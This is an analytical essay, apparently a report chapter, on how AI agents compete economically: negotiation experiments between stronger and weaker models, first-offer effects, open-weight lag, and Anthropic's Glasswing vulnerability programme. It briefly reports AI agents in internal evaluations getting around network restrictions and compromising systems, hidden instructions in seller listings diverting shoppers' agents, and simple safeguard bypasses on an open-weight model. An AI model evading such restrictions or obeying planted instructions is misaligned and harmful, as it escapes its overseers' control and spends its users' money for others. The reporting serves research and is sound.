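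Detection alone can take too long. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised some of the company's systems. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors want organisations to name a person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out, and to give a supervisor the authority to stop it. A person held responsible might refuse every risky case, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and his co-authors therefore want reviewers to judge a decision by whether it was reasonable, not by how it turned out.

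They attribute the loss of human judgement to how people run organisations, which people can change. But they accept part of the selection argument, since a developer that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. So they first ask developers to publish who can stop a system and how long checking takes. A developer can do this alone without slowing down, although publishing this information doesn't stop anything by itself.

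### Where people are likely to keep the decision

The balance between these pressures depends on what an organisation loses by waiting for a person to decide, and on whether anyone can hold it accountable for a mistake.

| Decision | What waiting for a person costs | Who can punish a mistake | Likely role for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed share trades | The whole trade | The market, often within minutes | Setting limits in advance |
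| Intercepting missiles | Possibly many lives | Commanders, afterwards | Switching automatic fire on and off |
| Choosing targets on land | Some targets may escape | Often nobody outside the armed forces | Approving each strike, with less time to think |
| Treating patients | Usually little | Patients, regulators and courts | Deciding, with advice from AI |

Even in the fastest contests, people can decide beforehand what a machine may do. Stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must move to halt trading, so nobody has to choose a threshold during a panic. Setting limits in advance preserves human judgement only over situations that somebody foresaw, and it works better on an exchange, where everyone follows the same rules, than between enemies.

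Targeting on land is the hardest of these cases to predict. A person often has time to think, but a commander who fears being slower than the enemy has a reason not to use that time. People harmed by a mistake can rarely sue anyone. The American military rejected the claim of the man who survived the 2019 attack in Syria. It opened a second review after journalists investigated, but never released the results.

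## How much a stronger or faster AI agent gains against a weaker one

The views differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about how much a slight lead earns. In a race between trading firms, arriving a few microseconds late means getting nothing, so a tiny lead is worth paying for. If a slightly better system earns only slightly more, a firm can wait until better systems get cheaper. Researchers have begun to let AI agents trade and negotiate with one another to measure how much more the better ones gain.

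A better agent can earn more for its owner by negotiating a better price or by finding a deal that a weaker agent would miss. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. A sale makes them $20 better off in total, and the price determines how they split it. An agent that gets the seller $25 instead of $15 takes the extra $10 from the buyer. An agent that finds this buyer when a weaker one would have found nobody, and sells at $20, also earns the seller an extra $10, but it makes the buyer $10 better off too.

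### A market with strong and weak agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in its San Francisco office $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again.

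Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market counted, and participants learned which one after filling in a survey. In that market, which was all-Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

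| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so a better agent improved the price by roughly an eighth of the mean, whether it was buying or selling. The average participant made five or six deals, which would make the advantage worth about $14 over the week. Some differences were much larger. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was.

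The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap overstates what a weak buying agent costs its owner, because the two averages cover different goods. For the same item, the estimated cost is $2.45.

These price gains are all transfers. The two extra deals might have enlarged the total, but an Opus agent that buys the only snowboard also stops a Haiku agent from buying it. The real market, which was all-Opus, produced 186 of the 782 deals across the four markets, while the three that didn't count averaged 199. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so there is little sign that weaker agents made the whole market smaller. The comparison is rough because the third was also all-Opus.

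People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Someone who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to pay for a better agent, so rivals may not rush to match one another even where it would be profitable. A company that tracks what it pays its suppliers would probably notice sooner than someone selling a bike.

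Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once asking prices were accounted for, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant.

Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, trading small items with colleagues. Anthropic also notes that Opus agents may have found better trading partners, in which case the price estimates overstate the benefit of bargaining skill alone. The experiment compared one developer's best model with its smallest, so it doesn't show what a firm would gain from a model a few months newer than its rival's.

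### A small change in price can be most of the profit

An earlier test used much more expensive goods. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested, played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When one of three weaker models sold instead, the seller received 7% to 14% less than in that baseline. The buyer paid only 1% to 2% more when a weaker model bought. Houses dominate these last two figures, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

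The difference between buyers and sellers probably comes from the retail price. A weak buyer that pays full price loses only the 6% discount a strong one would have won, whereas a strong buyer can push a weak seller down to its costs or below. In Project Deal, where nobody had a retail price to fall back on, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

A seller can lose most of its profit by giving up a few percent of the price. Suppose a dealer pays $24,000 for a car and lists it at $30,000. At the 6.1% discount that DeepSeek-R1 gave, the dealer makes about $4,170. GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, gave the same buyer an average discount of 17.4%, which would leave the dealer with about $800. The 12% drop in price cuts the profit by 81%. A supermarket earns only a few cents on each dollar of sales, so a smaller discount would do the same damage.

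A seller's profit also depends on how many sales it closes. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest negotiator as both buyer and seller, but it closed relatively few sales. GPT-4.1 was slightly less tough but closed more sales, and it made 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Some of that extra profit came at buyers' expense, and some from sales that a worse negotiator would have lost.

### Making the total larger and taking a larger share

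*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured the two kinds of gain separately in 9,840 negotiations. A manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent must agree on a quantity and a total payment for a product that costs 30 per unit to make and sells in shops for 60. Only the retailer's agent knows whether demand is high or low. The quantity determines how much profit the agents can share, since ordering too little loses sales and ordering too much leaves unsold stock. The payment determines how they split that profit.

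They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. At first, they paired each model with a copy of itself. The most capable model from each company achieved 98.9% of the possible profit on average, the middle ones 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models agreed to a contract that would lose money for one side, against their instructions, while the most capable models never did. Nearly all of these contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering.

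Next, they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

If the better model costs little, using it is a dominant strategy for both sides. A buyer that upgrades gains 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller and 2.7 against the stronger one. A seller that upgrades gains 6.7 points against the weaker buyer and 14.4 against the stronger one. The buyer's upgrade therefore gives the seller more reason to upgrade, while the seller's upgrade gives the buyer less. These effects are opposite whenever two sides divide a fixed total, because any points that one gains the other loses, so strategic complementarity can hold for only one side.

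If both upgrade, the buyer gets 37.9%, less than the 41.9% it got when both used the weaker model. Switching back alone would cut its share further, to 35.2%.

Ability was a poor guide to which model would win when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, achieved 98.7% of the possible profit when it negotiated with itself, slightly more than GPT-5.2. But it kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. As sellers against the other two companies' best models, GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9%. Gemini opened with aggressive demands, while Qwen tended to ask for slightly more than its costs and then concede. Swapping the buyer and seller in these pairings shifted 7 to 18 percentage points of the profit, compared with about 17 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

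Patience affected each side's share of the profit more than ability did. An agent was less patient if a deal lost more value for it with every extra round of negotiation. Each agent's prompt stated its rate of loss, and both agents knew both rates. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the profit when the seller was the impatient side and about 26% when the buyer was. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in shares to patience and 8% to ability, but the factors in that calculation explained only about 15% of all the variation. The other 85% includes chance and differences between the companies' models.

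Patience is easy to change, so it can't give a firm much of a lasting advantage over rivals that can edit their own prompts. It may also matter less outside the experiment, where a seller has no reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry. This could be why a request for tough bargaining did so little in Project Deal, since it changed an agent's manner but not what either side stood to lose by waiting.

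The most capable models also took the longest to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. In theory, perfectly rational agents would need 1.25. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller partly by holding out for longer, but if every round costs money, holding out reduces the available profit. After subtracting the cost of delay, Qwen3-Max achieved only 50.8% of the possible profit, less than any of the three weakest models, while the older and quicker Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 79.3%. A round between two programs takes seconds, so the delay usually matters only if a person has to approve each offer or another firm might take the deal first.

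### Skills that don't come together

An agent that is good at one part of negotiating can be bad at another. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated a job offer covering several issues, such as salary and location, and each side could give way on what it cared about least. Pairs of trained business students achieved 87.4% of the possible joint gain on average. GPT-5 achieved 96.0% with a copy of itself, but Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, achieved only 80.0%.

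Extra software narrowed such gaps. The researchers added one module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that planned each round. Together, the modules raised Opus to 90.3% but did little for GPT-5. In contests between different models over several issues, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh out of 13 when all the models had the software. A firm with a weaker model may therefore be able to catch up without waiting for a better one.

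Understanding the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, they gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. Giving the seller this list lowered its score from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

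The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the list. They used it to offer buyers what they wanted but asked for little in return. The final price was almost the same whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred model of car or interior. Information slightly raised the two sides' combined result, from 1.096 when neither had a list to 1.148 when both did. These experiments used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, and newer models may exploit what they know more effectively.

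Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, go further and conclude that better models don't negotiate better. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house the seller would sell for at least $225,000 and the buyer would buy for at most $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits. But each model played only against itself, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one, as GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-mini.

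### When the first offer wins

In all these experiments, a better agent earns more by bargaining well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger reward for answering first. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with its agent, receive proposals and pay. In one version, 100 customers choose among 300 Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music, and gets nothing from a restaurant that lacks even one of them. Otherwise, the customer's benefit is the meal's value, set at twice its average price, minus the price paid.

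Good agents increased the total benefit in this market by matching customers with suitable restaurants. When the system gave them the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the better ones still beat a rule of always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

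But the agents rarely compared proposals. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first one to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, but even then the first won 60% of the time and the third 13%. These figures don't show how much better a late proposal would have to be to win.

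Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $12, $11 and $10, and their agents reply after one, two and three seconds respectively. A customer's agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays $12. The restaurant charging $10 would gain nothing by cutting its price to $9, but it could win the customer by replying in under a second, and could then charge $12 too. If all three restaurants paid for faster software, the meals would be no better. The reward for speed is as steep as in the London share races, even though a dinner order doesn't have to go to the fastest restaurant.

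When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them.

This problem should be much easier to fix than the race on stock exchanges. Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders and process them in batches, which requires an exchange to change its rules. A customer can get the same benefit by using an agent that waits ten seconds and compares the replies that have arrived. Once enough agents do this, businesses have little to gain from replying within one second instead of five.

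It isn't clear whether newer models still take the first proposal. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between real New York hotels. Five small open-weight models picked the first hotel in the list at least 88% of the time, while the rest responded to what the hotels offered. But the models saw all the hotels at once, so they never had to decide whether to wait for another offer. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that two small GPT-5.4 models strongly preferred whichever of two software tools came first in a list. The two descriptions were identical in that test, so the preference didn't harm the user.

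Newer models show more direct evidence of haste when they sell. In *PrefBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus negotiated prices with buyers whose willingness to pay they didn't know. Each model settled in the first round in nearly 99% or more of its negotiations, even though its instructions warned against seeking only a quick agreement. All three earned far less than a simple program that started high and lowered its price step by step.

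Moving first can also mean naming the first price, which has a smaller and less certain effect. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggling over a camera agreed on higher prices when the seller opened higher, and on lower prices when the buyer made the first offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a market with many traders, where the first offer influenced the opening offers of both buyers and sellers. But Liang and Xu's buyers got 54.1% of the profit when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they didn't. Their agents had formulas for each contract's value, so they may have relied less on the first number they saw.

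### Agents that can be tricked

A weak agent can lose far more to deception than to hard bargaining. Bansal and his co-authors also let some businesses make false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, or insert hidden instructions telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

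The five small models in Kireyev's test have a similar weakness. A booking site that put its most profitable hotel first would control at least 88% of their choices. The benefit of ability here has something like a threshold. An agent below it can lose its owner the whole value of a purchase, but once an agent is above it, becoming even harder to fool adds little. Money spent on getting past the threshold also helps honest businesses, because customers who can't be tricked leave sellers no reason to try, so the money isn't wasted in a race.

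### Paying for speed and for judgement

Some customers pay for speed alone. In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produced answers of the same quality up to two and a half times as quickly, at six times the price.

Customers might pay such a price to beat a rival or just because they dislike waiting. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour is waiting for a task that takes 30 minutes and costs $2.50 at the normal speed. In fast mode, it takes 12 minutes and costs $15. The programmer's employer pays $12.50 more and saves $30 worth of time, without taking anything from a competitor. A trader who paid the same $12.50 to react first to a company's results would gain mainly at other traders' expense. The price also partly reflects the developer's costs, since a chip that serves each customer faster can usually serve fewer customers at once.

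Forecasting contests measure judgement rather than speed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

A firm that employed such forecasters would have had a clear advantage in 2025 over a rival that relied on bots, and almost none by the summer of 2026. What the firm loses when its rivals catch up depends on how it uses its forecasts. A clothing company that predicts demand better is like the farmer in the earlier example, and still makes fewer unwanted coats after its rivals have equally good bots. An investment fund is more like the grain trader, and loses its profit once others have the same forecasts.

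## How long a lead lasts and who ends up with the money

A better AI model gives its owner an advantage only until rivals have one as good. The lead is easiest to measure against open-weight models, because anyone can use one from the day its developer publishes the weights.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since the first publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed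 model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If a new model that was also 64 days behind came out every 100 days, the lag would climb from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114. Measuring the lag only on release days avoids this rise and fall, but that figure has varied a good deal.

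| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to estimate that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

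The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index made up of security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, six to seven months before Lee and Barry published their estimate in October. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so counting to its release instead would shorten the lag by about a month or more. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

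Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, open-weight models lagged by six to ten months.

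Closed models improved unusually quickly in the spring of 2026. AISI did not know whether open-weight models would keep up, but they more or less did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, five months after the closed model appeared in June.

When models improve quickly, a model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

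### Why a lag on tests can mislead

Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, while the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis. Developers can train a model on the kinds of problem that appear in public tests, but they can't do this as easily for every office job. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

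Comparisons between released models also leave out unreleased ones, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with those. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Fable 5.1 for three months before selling it, its real lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December would have been about six months instead of three. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one.

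Outsiders can easily misjudge these private leads. When Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind in building a comparably powerful model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it scored 162 on Epoch AI's security index, just behind Mythos Preview's 165.

A lag in ability is also a poor guide to how customers divide their money. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a website that lets customers switch easily between models from many developers. From May to September 2025, closed models handled almost 80% of the text on the site and took nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much as open models did for the same amount of text.

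Usage then shifted quickly toward open-weight models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that by June 2026 they accounted for 69% of the text that OpenRouter could classify as coming from either open-weight or closed models. If closed models still earned six times as much for the same amount of text, they would have kept about 73% of the revenue with 31% of the use. Leaders can therefore keep most of the revenue even after followers take over most of the use. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market and attracts people who like to switch models, so open-weight models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

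Some customers pay more for closed models because a small difference in ability can save a lot of time. Suppose a closed model completes 90% of a programmer's tasks, an open-weight model completes 80%, and each failure costs $50 worth of the programmer's time. The closed model is then worth $5 more per task. If the models improve to 99.5% and 99%, it is worth only 25 cents more, and its developer needs harder tasks to justify its price. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

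AISI compared the cost of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

### A head start in software security

Software security is a good test of how much a lead is worth when using it takes longer than the lead lasts. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and build working attacks on its own. Anthropic gave early access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

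Mythos Preview's head start lasted about five months, by Anthropic's account. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building cyberattacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but the US government's tests also rated the model highly. It was still slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

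The defenders found far more flaws than they could fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software, which volunteers and companies share freely and much of the internet depends on.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
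| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this outside review, some of which may be false alarms.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. Its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and found only 217 marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The two companies' totals for reported flaws nearly match, so they mainly disagree about how many of those flaws maintainers have fixed. Maintainers had fixed 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's.

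Anthropic's count of fixes rose from 421 in early September to 629 in early November. At that rate, fixing the flaws that maintainers already knew about would take more than three years. Most of the possible flaws had not yet reached a maintainer.

AI can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service sends reports to projects that ask for them, which moves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor,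 and had nine still to assess.

These figures make 37,966 a poor measure of what the early access achieved. The outside security firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but a confirmed flaw may not be dangerous. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

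A discovery also loses value while it waits for review. The ledger marked two findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 two months later. Maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. These figures don't prove that attackers found the same flaws, but they show how quickly a flaw can stop being secret when many people are searching.

Companies with their own security staff seem to have made better use of the lead. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German website, points out that the public ledger omits fixes partners make to their own software, so it understates what the programme achieved. The companies' apparent advantage fits Teece's argument about complementary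 assets. Oracle had engineers who knew its software and a way of sending updates to its customers, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Suppose defenders know of 5,000 flaws and can fix 100 a month. A five-month lead lets them fix 500, or 10%. A ten-month lead, or a five-month lead with twice as many people working on fixes, lets them fix 1,000. Finding another 5,000 flaws would help only if some were more dangerous than those already waiting. Anthropic gives priority to the most severe flaws, so the first 500 fixes should matter more than later ones, though an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain.

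AI might also speed up the fixing, but it wasn't reliable enough in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six complex flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are not a representative sample, and routine ones may be easier to fix.

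Even a correct fix protects people only after they install it. Once published, it also shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-weight model could use this information to build attacks before users received the update. Publishing a fix can therefore start another race, in which the attacker is already as well equipped as the defender.

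There is little sign so far that attackers have used the flaws Claude found. VulnCheck identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, BISI expected the early access to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage, because securing critical infrastructure may take years while AI improves within months.

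### Whether early adopters grow faster

Businesses that adopt AI early face a similar problem, because they may need longer to reorganise their work than their rivals need to buy the same model. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of how adopters fare, covers 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT. It used employees' résumés to measure how much American companies invested in AI. Companies that invested one standard deviation more (a typical difference between firms) grew their sales by about 20% more over the eight years, or roughly 2% a year. Their employment and stock market value also grew more, by similar amounts.

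Fast-growing companies might have had more money to spend on AI, so Babina and colleagues looked at where each company had usually recruited. Some had long hired graduates of universities that happened to be strong in AI, which made it easier for them to find AI specialists later. These companies invested more in AI and grew faster, so AI probably caused some of the growth. The method would overstate AI's effect if the same universities also supplied better engineers of other kinds.

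The growth came mainly from new products, and the researchers found no clear rise in productivity. It was concentrated among companies that were already large, which supports the view that a strong firm can keep its lead. But the study compares companies that invested more with those that invested less, so it can't separate the advantage of moving first from the advantage of having AI at all. Higher sales also don't necessarily mean higher profits.

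Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI raised output per worker by about 4% in the European Union, with no fall in employment so far, and that medium-sized and large firms benefited most. They used survey data from more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each European firm's use of AI from how much similar American firms used it, because a European firm's good management can't affect what American firms do. But if another technology was raising productivity in the same industries on both sides of the Atlantic, the estimate would include its effect too.

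Many managers haven't noticed a gain. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If one firm in five gained 20% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 4%. Managers could also miss a small gain that shows up only in data from thousands of firms.

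Early adopters may also do worse before they do better. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that American manufacturers' productivity fell at first when they adopted AI, then grew more strongly later. A firm that gave up after a year might conclude that AI was useless. A follower that also has to reorganise its factories will face some of the same losses after the first mover has got past them.

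### Returns that fade in finance

Returns are easier to measure for investment funds, because researchers can see many of their holdings and the prices of the shares they trade. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues measured how closely funds' trades followed the kind of information that ChatGPT can extract from companies' conference calls with investors. After ChatGPT's release, hedge funds that relied on such information earned 2% to 4% a year more than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of fund had no comparable gain.

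The comparison with earlier years makes it less likely that these funds had always been better. But they chose to adopt AI, and they might have hired new analysts or bought better data at the same time. The difference between hedge funds and other funds suggests that the tool alone wasn't enough, since anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Traders don't choose when outages happen, so this is fairly strong evidence that investors' use of ChatGPT caused some trading, but it doesn't show that they made money.

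In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang examined whether such profits last. They asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then calculated the return from buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The predictions worked best for small companies and bad news, where prices adjust more slowly.

The strategy became less profitable as more investors began using language models. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from about 6.5 at the end of 2021 to 3.7 in 2022, 2.3 in 2023 and 1.2 in early 2024. We would expect such a fall if other investors were acting on the same headlines. But part of it came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and market conditions changed, so the study can't show how much of the fall rivals caused. The early returns were also simulated by applying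 GPT-4 to headlines published before any trader could have used the model.

An older study, McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), separates these explanations better. It followed 97 patterns that academics had found in share returns. Returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, when few traders could have known about a pattern. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the original data. A pattern that originally earned 10% a year would therefore earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards. The first fall suggests that some patterns were partly luck. Most of the second fall probably came from investors who read the research and traded on it.

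If using AI to trade on news follows the same course, early users will keep some advantage for years, but funds that adopt it late will pay for a tool that earns them much less.

### How the groups divide the money

Adding up AI companies' revenues exaggerates how much money AI brings in, because the same dollar passes through several companies. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for legal software. The software company pays $60 of this to an AI developer, the developer pays $40 to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays $25 to a chipmaker. The four companies' revenues add up to $225, although the law firm spent only $100. If the software saves the law firm $300 worth of work, it is worth three times what the firm paid.

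So far, chip makers have made the largest profits. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, had revenue of $216 billion and profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. It earns this whether or not the companies that buy its chips recover what they paid. In Teece's terms, Nvidia owns the scarce asset that every AI developer needs.

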